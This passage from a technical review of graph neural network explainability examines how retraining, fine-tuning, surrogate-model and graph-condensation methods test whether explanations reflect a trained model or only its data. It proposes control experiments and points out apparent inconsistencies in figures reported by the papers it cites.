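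Conversely, Reproducibility⁺ can be high when the explanation is wrong. If the explainer wrongly marks the side chain as important, a new GNN can learn the task from side chains alone and score 1, even though the target GNN doesn't use them.

The benchmark has separate evidence that such redundancy is common. Kosan and colleagues ran GNNExplainer several times on the same GNN with different random seeds and kept ten edges each time. They measured the overlap between two explanations as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either. The overlap was about 0.47 on Mutagenicity and 0.18 on IMDB, yet the explanations preserved the GNN's predictions about equally well, so quite different subgraphs can evidently support the same prediction.

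Kosan and colleagues conclude that explainers capture some of the signals a GNN has learned but not all the signals in the data. They suspect the cause is post-hoc explanation, because an explainer applied after training has no information about how the GNN would respond to altered inputs or different seeds. They suggest training the GNN and the explainer together. This might make explanations more stable, but it wouldn't remove the redundancy, because a new GNN could still learn from the side chains no matter how the first model was explained.

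### Fine-tuning the explained model

Testing an explanation without any retraining has a different problem. If one deletes the marked edges and accuracy falls, the edges may have mattered, or the GNN may simply be failing on graphs unlike any it has seen. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, separate the two causes by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the original GNN on the altered graphs. They remove the top-ranked fraction *t* of edges from every training and test graph, fine-tune, and compute

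$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f_t(G_i^{-t}) = y_i\right]$$

Here $f_t$ is the fine-tuned GNN, $G_i^{-t}$ is a test graph without the removed edges, and $y_i$ is its true label. A higher score means the removal did more damage.

To check the method, Amara and colleagues built a dataset of random graphs, each with a house or a grid attached, and compared three artificial explainers. The correct explainer ranks the edges of the attached motif first, the random one ranks edges at random, and the inverted one reverses the correct ranking, putting the motif last. Removing the inverted explainer's top edges should not lower accuracy, since they carry no information about the class. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for all three. With fine-tuning, it fell sharply for the correct explainer once 10% of the edges were removed, which included the whole motif because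 motifs make up only 6.5% of the edges. Accuracy began to fall for the random explainer after 20% and stayed level for the inverted one.

The inverted explainer can even rank first on standard scores. Amara and colleagues measure faithfulness by how little the probability of the true class changes when the unmodified GNN receives only the explanation. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the inverted explainer had by far the best faithfulness.

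On all but one of the other datasets, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the correct ones. A house has six edges, so removing 30% of a graph's edges at random leaves the house intact only 12% of the time (0.7⁶). A good explainer therefore can't beat a random one by much. Amara and colleagues report that five explainers, including PGExplainer and RCExplainer, did no better than random, though they later list these two among the methods that score well. Kosan and colleagues had recommended RCExplainer, partly because its explanations preserve predictions when the GNN is not retrained.

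MUTAG again appears to be highly redundant. After Amara and colleagues removed a random half of the edges and fine-tuned the model, accuracy was still 85%. How the edges are removed also matters. When 90% were removed in the correct explainer's order, accuracy fell by about 10 points if the edges were given a weight of zero. It fell further if they were deleted from the graph, though the paper reports the drop as 18 points in one passage and 28 in another.

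Fine-tuning starts from the target's parameters, which ties the test more closely to the target than training from scratch does. But every parameter can still change, and fine-tuning uses the true labels. In the example with side chains, a GNN that had relied on nitro groups could switch to side chains during fine-tuning, and the correct explanation would get a low score.

### Removing features or keeping them

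Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, make a similar criticism of retraining tests for image classifiers. They argue that a test that removes the top-ranked pixels and retrains the model measures whether an explainer has found everything relevant to the task, but an explainer is meant to find what the model uses. They propose keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest.

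The change can reverse the conclusion about an explainer. Integrated Gradients, one of the explainers tested, scores each pixel by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The table gives percent accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed. A good explainer should score low in the "remove" column and high in the "keep" columns.

| Image set | Random pixels, retrain | Remove top pixels, retrain | Keep top pixels, retrain | Random pixels, last layer only | Keep top pixels, last layer only |
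|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.6 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 32.9 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 19.1 | 31.6 |
| STL-10 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 72.0 | 15.3 | 36.3 |

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients was the worst of the three explainers in the removal test and the best in the test that keeps the top-ranked pixels. Cai and colleagues trace much of this to pixels with negative scores, which count against the predicted class. These pixels rank last, so they stay in the image after the removal. In one image of a seven, they formed a shape like a one, and a retrained network can learn to classify such shapes as sevens. Keeping pixels also has a weakness, because the explainer selects them for a particular class and a retrained network might recognise that class from the positions of the missing pixels.

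For the last two columns, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned only the network's last layer. The frozen layers can't learn to use features they previously ignored, so the test stays closer to the explained model.

One could do the same with GDM by freezing the target's feature extractor and training only a new classifier on the interpretive graphs. The surrogate would resemble the target partly because they share an extractor, so the test would need a comparison with random training graphs. If those worked equally well, one could not attribute the resemblance to the interpretive graphs.

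### Explaining a different GNN

In the 2026 version of *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues use retraining to produce explanations instead of testing them. Many local explainers run a GNN on graphs with fractional edge weights, although the GNN was trained only on whole edges. Chen and colleagues therefore train a substitute GNN on both kinds of graph, with the true labels, and explain the substitute instead of the original. On MUTAG, this raised PGExplainer's score for finding the known motif from 0.533 to 0.774, where random ranking would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

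Two classifiers with nearly the lowest possible error provably share the same explanation, provided that the task has only one explanation and that adding irrelevant structure to a graph doesn't change it. Redundant patterns violate the first condition. If nitro groups and side chains predict the label equally well, one accurate GNN can use the nitro groups and another can use the side chains.

Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that this happened on MUTAG. The original GNN stayed accurate when the motif's edges had low weights and the other edges had high ones, so they infer that it may have relied on background structure. The substitute relied more on the motif. Its explanations may therefore match the chemistry better because it is a different model, and if so, they describe the original less well.

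### A close imitation can miss what makes the model accurate

In all these tests, the new model learns from true labels. Training it on the target model's outputs instead would make it reflect the target, but *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a model trained this way may miss part of the task. Eshbaugh trained neural networks to predict numbers, fitted a linear model to each network's predictions, and measured fit with R², the share of variation that a model accounts for.

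On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linear imitation accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions. For the actual costs, R² was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data, and only 0.67 for the imitation. The variation that the imitation missed included what made the network more accurate than the directly fitted linear model.

Agreement with the network also failed to track accuracy when the data changed. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices in areas with middling incomes, then tested it in the richest tenth. The imitation fitted the network about equally well in both, with an R² near 0.65. Yet its typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller in the rich areas. These are linear imitations in regression tasks, so the numbers don't carry over to GNNs, but the distinction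 between model fidelity and model utility does. A developer needs to measure both, because one doesn't reliably indicate the other.

### What a developer may want to know

One defence of GDM is that a developer may care more about the data than about one set of parameters. If ten graphs per class are enough to train a GNN that behaves much like the original, the developer learns which patterns in the data suffice for that behaviour. If those graphs contain chlorine but no nitro groups, for instance, the dataset contains a shortcut that any GNN might learn, and the developer can collect better data before retraining. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the surrogate and the target learned the same pattern.

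This is a good defence of GDM as a way to examine a dataset, but Nian and colleagues want more from an explanation. They motivate their work with a GNN that predicts the effects of medicines and has learned false patterns that violate chemical principles. Finding such a fault requires knowing which features that GNN uses. The target and the surrogate may agree on every test molecule because nitro groups and side chains always occur together, then disagree on a new drug that has only one of them.

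### Controls that would separate the two readings

Nian and colleagues ran none of the following checks. The easiest is to train a second GNN on the full data from a different random seed, without using it in the explanation method. Suppose the surrogate agrees with the target on 94% of the test graphs. If it also agrees with the second GNN on 94%, it has learned what GNNs generally learn from these data. If it agrees with the second GNN on only 88%, the interpretive graphs contain information specific to the target. The agreement between the two full-data GNNs also shows roughly what fidelity to expect from a good explanation. Detecting differences of this size takes a few hundred test graphs, so MUTAG is too small, but a tenth of Mutagenicity would be about enough.

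A stronger check uses two target models known to rely on different patterns. For example, in a dataset of molecules where nitro groups and chlorine always occur together, one target could learn from copies without the chlorine and the other from copies without the nitro groups. The explanation method is then run on the complete molecules with each target, and a surrogate is trained on each set of explanations. The test set has 50 molecules with only a nitro group and 50 with only chlorine. Each surrogate will follow its own target if the explanations reflect the targets, but the two surrogates will behave alike if the explanations reflect only the data. If both rely on nitro groups, for instance, they will agree with the first target on all 100 molecules and with the second on none.

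Wrong labels can serve the same purpose, as long as the explanation method receives the correct ones. A researcher could train a target with every bromine-containing molecule labelled harmless and see whether the surrogate inherits the error. GDM sorts the training graphs by label, so if it also received the wrong labels, the surrogate could learn the error from them rather than from the target.

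The last check needs no new target. It counts agreement only on the test graphs that the target gets wrong:

$$\text{Error agreement} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E}\mathbb{1}\left[\Phi^s(G_i) = \Phi(G_i)\right], \qquad E = \{i : \Phi(G_i) \neq y_i\}$$

Suppose there are two classes and 100 test graphs, and the target gets ten of them wrong.

| Surrogate's mistakes | Model utility | Model fidelity | Error agreement |
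|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten | 90% | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Five of the same and five others | 90% | 90% | 5 of 10 |
| Ten others | 90% | 80% | 0 of 10 |
| None | 100% | 90% | 0 of 10 |

A surrogate that is always right reproduces none of the target's mistakes, yet it has the same fidelity as one that shares half of them. Error agreement distinguishes the two. It is informative only alongside fidelity, because a surrogate that is always wrong would score 10 of 10. It also needs the second full-data GNN for comparison. If that GNN shares six of the ten mistakes, those six graphs are probably just hard, and a surrogate sharing six is not evidence that it reproduces anything specific to the target.

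On MUTAG, a target with the stated accuracy makes about two mistakes on 19 molecules, which is too few for this measure. Graph-SST5 suits the measure much better because the target makes at least 470 mistakes there. It also has five possible ratings, so a surrogate has to choose the same wrong rating to agree with the target's mistake.

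## How much of training a small set of graphs can reproduce

The controls in the previous section all compare finished models, but Nian and colleagues also make claims about the training process. They write that earlier global methods fail to recover the training procedure, and that GDM "presumably" simulates the training trajectory. Elsewhere they ask only that training on the interpretive graphs "recover a similar model". Reaching a similar model is easier than following a similar training trajectory, so a similar finished model is weak evidence that the trajectory was similar.

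### What a surrogate could share with the target

A surrogate can resemble the target model in at least six respects, each with its own test.

| Respect | Test |
|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Compare the share of test graphs that each model labels correctly |
| Final predictions | Count the test graphs to which both models give the same label |
| Predictions at each step | Save both models throughout training and compare their predictions at every saved step |
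| Embeddings | Check whether the same test graphs lie close together in both models |
| Path of the parameters | Start both models from the same parameters and measure the distance between them at each step |
| Order of learning | At each step, run both models on test graphs that contain only one of the patterns |

Model utility tests final accuracy and model fidelity tests final predictions, which can differ even when the accuracies are equal.

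Models that agree at the end of training may also have disagreed during it. Suppose a model has one weight for nitro groups and one for a certain side chain. It calls a molecule mutagenic if the weights of the patterns in the molecule add up to more than 0.5.

| Stage of training | Target (nitro, side chain) | Surrogate (nitro, side chain) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Middle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
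| End | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The finished models are identical, but halfway through training the target classifies a molecule with only a nitro group as mutagenic and the surrogate classifies it as non-mutagenic. If every test molecule has both patterns or neither, the two models agree on the whole test set at every stage, even though they learned the patterns in opposite orders. Their embeddings would still differ: if the embedding lists the weight of each pattern present, a molecule with both patterns is at (1, 0) in the target and (0, 1) in the surrogate halfway through training.

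Equal embeddings don't imply equal parameters. Suppose two hidden units multiply their input by 1 and 3, and the next layer multiplies their outputs by 2 and 5. An input of 1 gives 2 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 17. Swapping the two units, along with their outgoing weights, still gives 17, but the squared distance between the old and new parameters is 26. Two models with equal parameters at every step, however, do match in every other respect.

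Nian and colleagues' fidelity curve for MUTAG measures predictions at each step. GDM's loss compares only embeddings from the target, so a low loss doesn't show that the surrogate's embeddings resemble the target's.

### Gradient matching

GDM's loss comes from dataset distillation, the craft of making a small synthetic dataset on which a network trains to nearly the accuracy it reaches on the full data. Graph condensation does this for graphs. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Condensation for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced the first such method, GCond, and their derivation begins with the path of the parameters:

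$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D\left(\theta_t^{S},\, \theta_t^{\mathcal{T}}\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta_t^{S}$ and $\theta_t^{\mathcal{T}}$ are the parameters after *t* steps on the synthetic graph *S* and the real graph $\mathcal{T}$, *D* is a distance, and the average runs over random starting parameters. Minimising this directly would mean differentiating through the whole training run. Jin and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. If two models have the same parameters now and receive the same gradient, they will have the same parameters after the next step. Assuming that the two paths stay close, one can replace both sets of parameters with a single $\theta_t$ and match gradients instead:

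$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D\left(\nabla L(\theta_t; S),\, \nabla L(\theta_t; \mathcal{T})\right)\right]$$

For *D*, GCond adds up one minus the cosine for each pair of matching columns in the two gradients. This ignores length, so the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have a distance of zero even though the first moves the parameters ten times as far. *Graph Condensation* (2024), a survey, describes a later method, CTRL, which for this reason also matches length.

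GCond, a method for node classification, reduced a Reddit graph with 153,932 training nodes to 154 synthetic nodes. A GNN trained on the synthetic nodes kept 95.3% of the original test accuracy. The corresponding figures were 99.8% for Flickr and 99.0% for Citeseer. Jin and colleagues describe the method as imitating the training trajectory, but these figures measure only final accuracy.

### Whose training supplies the embeddings

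*Graph Condensation via Receptive Field Distribution Matching* (2022) points out that matching gradients guarantees similar training only for the architecture that produced the gradients. Its method, GCDM, instead matches distributions of node embeddings, much as GDM does for whole graphs.

GCDM and GDM differ in which training run they follow. According to *GCondenser*, a benchmark of condensation methods (Liu, Qiu and Huang, 2024), GCDM computes embeddings with a GNN trained on the condensed graph. GDM trains its GNN on the real graphs, so it follows the target's training trajectory, as an explanation of the target must. But a surrogate will leave that trajectory as soon as one of its updates differs, and GDM never measures how the interpretive graphs would affect the surrogate after that. GCDM follows the model that its synthetic data produce, but it no longer tracks the original.

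### Trajectory matching

Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, went back to comparing parameters, using images. They first train many networks on the real data and save each network's parameters after every epoch, or pass through the data. They call each saved sequence an expert trajectory. To improve the synthetic images, they pick a random point *t* on one of these trajectories and start a "student" network there. The student takes *N* training steps on the synthetic images, and they compare the result with the expert's parameters *M* steps further on:

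$$L = \frac{\left\lVert \hat{\theta}_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+M} \right\rVert^2}{\left\lVert \theta^*_{t} - \theta^*_{t+M} \right\rVert^2}$$

A hat marks the student's parameters and a star marks the expert's. If the expert moves from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and the student ends at (3, 3), the loss is 1/25, or 0.04. A student that hasn't moved has a loss of 1. The method then differentiates through the student's *N* steps and adjusts the pixels to reduce the loss. *N* is usually much smaller than *M*, so a few steps on synthetic images approximate the result of many steps on real ones.

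With ten images per class on CIFAR-10, the resulting networks were 65.3% accurate, compared with 48.9% for distribution matching and 84.8% for training on the full data.

The loss depends only on the two ends of each segment. In the toy example, a segment that runs from the start of training to the end has zero loss, although the models learned the patterns in opposite orders. Shorter segments would detect this difference, but very short ones generally gave less accurate networks. Cazenavette and colleagues also never start a segment late in training, when the parameters change little, so the method does not cover that part.

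They did test the parameters' path directly, on CIFAR-100 with one image per class. From a given starting point, they computed where a set number of steps on real data would take a network. They then trained on distilled images for 1,000 steps and recorded how close the network came to that destination. Networks trained on images from a gradient-matching method missed by more as the destination moved further away, while those trained on images from trajectory matching came much closer. Because the test records only the closest approach, a network could pass near the right places at the wrong times and still do well. Even so, it tests the parameters' path more directly than anything Nian and colleagues ran on GDM.

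Such distances should be compared with those between ordinary training runs, which can also end far apart. In *Unveiling Mode Connectivity in Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of GCNs that differed in only one respect, such as their initialisation or the order of the data. They then computed the loss of models on the straight line between the two finished sets of parameters. The barrier is the rise in loss along this line. For example, if both finished models have a loss of 0.2 and the worst point between them has a loss of 1.1, the barrier is 0.9. The barriers were low on the citation networks Cora and Citeseer. On Coauthor-CS, a network of researchers, and on the dataset Squirrel, accuracy collapsed along the line, although a curved path usually avoided the barrier. A surrogate that ends up far from the target may therefore be no further away than a second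 GCN trained on all the data.

### SFGC and GEOM

*Structure-free Graph Condensation* (2023) brought trajectory matching to graphs with a method called SFGC. The method produces synthetic nodes with no edges between them and encodes information about the original graph's structure in their features. A GNN then trains on these unconnected nodes.

Leaving out the edges often doesn't reduce accuracy. Liu, Qiu and Huang condensed Citeseer to 30 nodes and trained a GCN on them. When they condensed it with GCDM, the GCN reached 71.2% accuracy with edges and 72.8% without; with GCond, it reached 46.3% and 66.7%. But data that trains a model well can still be useless as an explanation, because a chemist couldn't find a nitro group in a list of unconnected nodes.

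Trajectory matching also has a weakness that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Complexity*, analyse. During condensation, every segment starts from the expert's own parameters. A model trained from scratch on the condensed graph has to start each segment wherever the previous one left it. After *n* + 1 segments, its distance from the expert is

$$\epsilon_{n+1} = \epsilon_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{n} \delta_{i+1} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i$$

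The matching error δ is how far a segment misses when it starts in the right place. The initialisation error *I* is the further change caused by starting in the wrong place. Suppose there is one parameter, each segment misses by 0.1, and each also adds half of the error it started with. The total error after each segment is then 0.1, 0.25, 0.475, 0.81 and 1.32, so five segments with a matching error of 0.1 each produce a total error 13 times as large. If each segment instead removed half of the error it started with, the total would never exceed 0.2. Matching short stretches of training therefore doesn't show how well the whole run matches.

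GEOM, a method by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, reduces these errors partly by training the experts on a curriculum that begins with easy nodes and gradually adds difficult ones. A node's difficulty is the entropy of the class labels of the node and its neighbours, which is 0 if they all share a class and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. With this and other changes, GEOM condensed Citeseer to 0.9% of its size and Reddit to 5% without reducing a GCN's accuracy.

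The curriculum is a drawback for explanation, because if a developer's GNN saw all its training nodes from the beginning, the condensed graph would imitate a different course of training. GEOM's labels are more promising. GEOM gives the condensed nodes class probabilities from fully trained GNNs, whereas GDM uses only the true labels. If the probabilities came from the GNN being explained, they could pass on some of its mistakes.

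### EXGC: explainers in the service of condensation

In *EXGC*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) use explanation to guide condensation, the reverse of GDM. They found that updating a fifth of the synthetic nodes achieved 93.7% of the total gain in accuracy on average, and that the result depended heavily on which nodes were updated. EXGC therefore uses an explainer such as GNNExplainer to score the importance of each node in the synthetic graph, and updates the most important nodes first.

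On Cora, this cut condensation time from 2,978 seconds with GCond to 689, and accuracy rose from 72.8% to 81.1%. Most of the speedup comes from updating only some of the nodes, since choosing them at random took 724 seconds. Choosing them with a simple gradient score took 689 seconds, and with GNNExplainer 1,162. The scores indicate which synthetic nodes matter for training, not what a GNN trained on the real graph has learned, so EXGC is "explainable" in a narrower sense than the methods in the earlier sections.

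### Distilled images mostly reflect early training

If a small dataset reproduces only part of training, a developer needs to know which part. In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this on CIFAR-10, using images distilled by four methods: gradient matching, distribution matching, trajectory matching, and backpropagation through time (BPTT), which differentiates through the training run.

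They first compared the predictions of networks with nearly the same test accuracy. For each set of distilled images, they trained a network and matched it with two other kinds. One kind had trained on a random 0.5% to 5% of the real images. The other had trained on all the real images but stopped early, after 40 steps for distribution matching and 130 for BPTT. With all four methods, the predictions of the network trained on distilled images matched those of the early-stopped networks more often than those of the subset-trained ones, even though their accuracy was similar.

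In the second experiment, Yang, Zhu and colleagues instead trained a network on real images for 300 steps, about one and a half passes through the data, and measured its accuracy on the distilled images during training. After step 150, accuracy stopped improving on the distilled images but was still improving on real test images. By then the network classified all the images from BPTT and trajectory matching correctly, so it could not improve further on those. The result is more informative for gradient and distribution matching, where accuracy levelled off at 70–80%.

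A third experiment measured the curvature of the loss, which is low when further training on a set of images would change the network little. For images from BPTT and trajectory matching, the curvature rose and then fell to a low level within the 300 steps. For images from gradient and distribution matching, it fluctuated too much to draw a conclusion, so only the first two experiments bear on GDM's family of methods.

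If graphs behave the same way, interpretive graphs will show what a GNN learns first and leave out what it learns later. For a model that learns nitro groups early and amine groups late, the explanation might contain only nitro groups. This has to be tested on graphs. The study's distribution matching used untrained networks, whereas GDM follows a network through training, and its last steps in each run can influence the result most. A developer could repeat the first experiment on a large molecule dataset by comparing GDM's surrogate with early-stopped and subset-trained GCNs of the same accuracy.

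Some distilled images have pixel values outside the normal range, and clipping BPTT's values to that range lowered the trained network's accuracy from 58% to 44%. GDM optimises fractional edges, but the reader sees graphs with whole edges, so a fair test of its explanations has to train the surrogate on those whole-edge graphs.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues also found that a distilled image's appearance is a poor guide to what it contributes. They removed one distilled image at a time, retrained the network, and measured the image's influence as the rise in loss on each real test image. If the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the influence is 0.7. Influence correlated only weakly with similarity between the two images, but the test images that a distilled image helped with often shared a clear theme. One distilled image mainly helped with yellow cars and another with cars in parking lots. The same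 calculation would suit GDM. With ten graphs per class and two classes, it would take 20 retrainings on tiny datasets and show which real molecules each interpretive graph helps a surrogate to classify.

### Condensed graphs that suit one architecture

*Position: Graph Condensation Needs a Reset* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, ICML 2026) criticises methods that match gradients or trajectories. Most of these methods train a GNN on the full data to produce data that are supposed to make such training unnecessary. Because gradients depend on the architecture, the loss function and the optimiser, the condensed graphs also "primarily reflect that specific training dynamics".

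Their evidence comes from training another kind of GNN on the condensed graph. On GCond's graph for Cora, a GCN reached 77.30% accuracy, but a graph attention network (GAT) reached only 13.21%. With GCSR, a related method, accuracy on PubMed fell from 79.94% for a GCN to 32.01% for a GAT. Cora has seven classes and PubMed three, so both GATs did about as well as guessing. The next table gives percent accuracy on Flickr, condensed to 0.5%.

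| Training data | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCond | 44.1 | 40.2 | 13.7 |
| GDEM | 46.3 | 25.4 | 14.1 |
| Bonsai | 48.7 | 48.2 | 45.0 |
| Random nodes | 44.8 | 43.6 | 42.7 |
| Full graph | 50.9 | 51.4 | 45.4 |

Bonsai selects representative pieces of the real graph without matching gradients, and its data work for all three architectures.

This dependence is a defect for condensation, since users want data that will train whatever model they try next, but it may be a merit for explanation. Nian and colleagues distinguish the two goals, saying that condensation should give high accuracy from little data, while an interpretation should identify the patterns behind the target's behaviour. Graphs that train every architecture equally well presumably describe the data, whereas graphs that reflect one configuration's training might describe the model. The need for full training is no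 objection either, because the developer has to train the target anyway. Gupta and colleagues similarly concede that, for companies that use a single architecture, data tailored to it may be worth more than general-purpose data.

However, poor transfer does not show that a condensed graph records the target's training. GDEM matches the real graph's eigenvectors, which describe its large-scale structure, and Gupta and colleagues classify it as independent of the model. It still fell from 46.3% to 25.4% on the GAT. Transfer can also fail for simpler reasons. For instance, a GAT can't learn to weight neighbours from condensed data without edges. An explanation should also be specific to one trained model, but interpretive graphs that work for all GCNs and no GATs would describe how GCNs in general learn from the data.

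### How one training step changes a prediction

A formula from research on GNN training shows what a small set of graphs would have to do to reproduce predictions at each step. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How Graph Neural Networks Learn*, write the effect of one step of gradient descent on the prediction for an unseen input *x*′ as

$$f_{t+1}(x') = f_t(x') + \eta \sum_{x} \Theta_t(x, x')\left(y(x) - f_t(x)\right)$$

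The sum runs over the training examples, and each contributes its current error, *y* − *f*. The neural tangent kernel, Θ, measures how similarly the model's outputs for *x* and *x*′ respond to a change in the parameters. The formula assumes a squared-error loss and small steps.

For example, a model might train on two molecules, a mutagenic one with label 1 and a harmless one with label 0, and currently predict 0.5 for both. With a step size of 0.1, a training step raises the prediction for an unseen molecule with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 to them by 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.03. A single synthetic graph with label 1, a prediction of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.6 has the same effect on that molecule. But the same training step lowers the prediction for another unseen molecule, with similarities of 0.2 and 0.8, by 0.03, and the synthetic graph lowers it only if its similarity to that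 molecule is negative. To reproduce a training step, a small set of graphs has to match this sum for every test molecule at once, and do so again at the next step, when the errors and similarities have changed.

Yang, Wu and colleagues found that in node classification the kernel tends to align with the graph's adjacency matrix, because message passing builds the graph into every gradient. To see how much this alignment explains, they replaced the kernel with a power of the adjacency matrix and ran the formula without a neural network. This procedure, called residual propagation, reached 70.1% accuracy on a large graph of research papers, compared with 71.7% for a trained GNN. On a graph of products, it reached 78.3%, compared with 75.6% for the GNN.

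Residual propagation has no trainable parameters, so it has no parameter path to compare with a GNN's. Similar accuracy therefore can't be evidence that two systems learned by changing their parameters in the same way. The alignment also suggests that two GNNs with the same architecture will share some of their learning behaviour whatever they train on, so a fidelity curve like the one for MUTAG should include a surrogate trained on random real graphs, to show how much similarity arises even when the graphs aren't specially chosen.

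### A known dependence on training patterns

The most convincing test of recovery would use a target model with a known peculiarity that its accuracy doesn't reveal. *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, October 2026) provides several such models. In the synthetic benchmark PATTERN, a GNN has to label the nodes of a small random graph, the pattern, planted in a larger host graph. The hosts are always new, but the benchmark has only 100 patterns, all of which occur in both the training and test graphs.

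A program that only looks up the training patterns scores 96.6% on the official test, higher than any published GNN, but 50.6% on patterns it hasn't seen. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi then retrained five published networks and tested them on new graphs. The last column compares patterns seen in training with new ones of the same sizes.

| Network | Official test | New patterns | Drop from familiar to new |
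|---|---|---|---|
| GatedGCN-PE | 86.7 | 86.2 | 0.4 |
| GRIT | 87.2 | 85.7 | 1.1 |
| CKGConv | 88.5 | 84.5 | 3.4 |
| GRASS | 90.4 | 81.9 | 8.1 |
| PPGT | 90.7 | 82.4 | 8.1 |

The two networks that do best on the official test do worst on new patterns, so their advantage comes from patterns in the training data. GatedGCN-PE shows no detectable dependence on those patterns.

A surrogate that has recovered GRASS's training behaviour should show the same drop; if it matches GRASS's official score without the drop, it has learned the task in another way. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained CKGConv with a new pattern in every graph, its score on unseen patterns rose by about two points and its advantage on the familiar ones disappeared. An explanation method applied to this version and the original should produce surrogates that differ in the same way. GDM would first need adapting, since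 PATTERN is a node-labelling task and GDM matches embeddings of whole graphs.

A small explanation will probably fail part of this test. If it consists of 20 graphs with one pattern each, a surrogate trained on it can memorise at most 20 of the 100 patterns. Testing the surrogate on those 20, on the other 80 and on new patterns would show what it retained. It could do fairly well without memorising any, because a pattern's nodes tend to have more links than the host's. Logistic regression on a node's number of links and the size of the graph scores 85.2% on the official test. A reader given such an explanation of GRASS would learn that the model picks out well-connected nodes, but not that it relies on memorised patterns or that, on new patterns, it scores more than four points below a slightly richer logistic regression.

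## Comparing methods whose explanations take different forms

GDM's explanation is a set of graphs, GLGExplainer's is a formula, and GnnXemplar's is a few sentences. These methods are hard to rank because most tests work with only one of these forms. A surrogate model can't be trained on a formula, and rule fidelity can't be measured for a graph without a rule. Researchers have dealt with this by converting one method's output into another's form, but the conversion can determine the result of the comparison.

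### Turning a formula into training graphs

Nian and colleagues needed graphs to test GLGExplainer by retraining. For each of GLGExplainer's concepts, they produced two graphs from the pieces of local explanations with the highest probability. They then trained surrogates on the graphs from one, five and ten concepts. The table compares these, in percent, with surrogates trained on one, five and ten GDM graphs per class.

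| Dataset | Setting | GDM fidelity | GLGExplainer fidelity | GDM utility | GLGExplainer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 1 | 81.05 | 72.16 | 71.92 | 92.54 |
| MUTAG | 5 | 92.63 | 74.78 | 77.19 | 100.00 |
| MUTAG | 10 | 94.73 | 74.78 | 82.45 | 100.00 |
| Shape | 1 | 32.00 | 64.88 | 93.33 | 93.33 |
| Shape | 5 | 88.00 | 74.46 | 96.66 | 71.12 |
| Shape | 10 | 84.00 | 81.06 | 100.00 | 73.54 |

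At the largest setting on MUTAG, GDM leads GLGExplainer by 20 points in model fidelity but trails it by almost 18 points in model utility. Nian and colleagues call GLGExplainer's results promising and suggest combining the method with their own framework.

The MUTAG figures probably don't all refer to the same target model. A surrogate with 100% utility is always right, so it agrees with the target exactly when the target is right, and its fidelity must equal the target's accuracy. That would make the target 74.78% accurate, but the paper reports 88.63%. GLGExplainer's result for one concept also fits a target accuracy of 74.78% but not 88.63%. Nian and colleagues may have tested GLGExplainer with a weaker target or on different molecules. If so, its surrogates lost fidelity by being right where that target was wrong, and the 20-point gap is no evidence that GDM's graphs describe a model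 better. The table may instead use the cosine version of fidelity for GLGExplainer, in which case the two fidelity columns measure different things.

The perfect utility is surprising because it means a GCN trained on about 20 fragments did better than one trained on the whole training set. On Shape, one concept yields only two graphs, which cover at most two of the four classes. A surrogate trained on them should get about half of the test graphs right, but the reported figure is 93.33%. GDM's entry has the same value and standard deviation, so this may be a copying error.

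Even with correct figures, the comparison would not test GLGExplainer's formula, because the conversion discards it. Suppose GLGExplainer perfectly recovers the rule for BAMultiShapes, where class 1 requires exactly two motifs. Its concepts are then a house, a grid and a wheel. A graph consisting of just one of these motifs belongs to class 0, so the surrogate would have no correct examples of class 1 to train on.

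A better conversion would draw one graph for each combination of motifs that the formula distinguishes. Three motifs have eight combinations, three of which belong to class 1. Training a surrogate on these eight graphs would at least give it the information in the formula, though it might need more examples to learn the rule.

### Turning graphs into a rule

Armgaan and colleagues made the opposite conversion when they compared GnnXemplar with GNNInterpreter. They used "or" to join GNNInterpreter's graphs for a class, which gives the rule "a node belongs to this class if its neighbourhood contains at least one of these graphs". They did the same for GCNeuron, which looks for subgraph patterns that activate individual neurons.

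GNNInterpreter's rules had a fidelity of 0.50 on Citeseer and Minesweeper and 0.47 on BA-Shapes, compared with at least 0.86 for GnnXemplar. Armgaan and colleagues could not apply the rules to the other five datasets, because the nodes have continuous features and two neighbourhoods almost never match exactly. GCNeuron scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on five datasets and ran out of memory on three.

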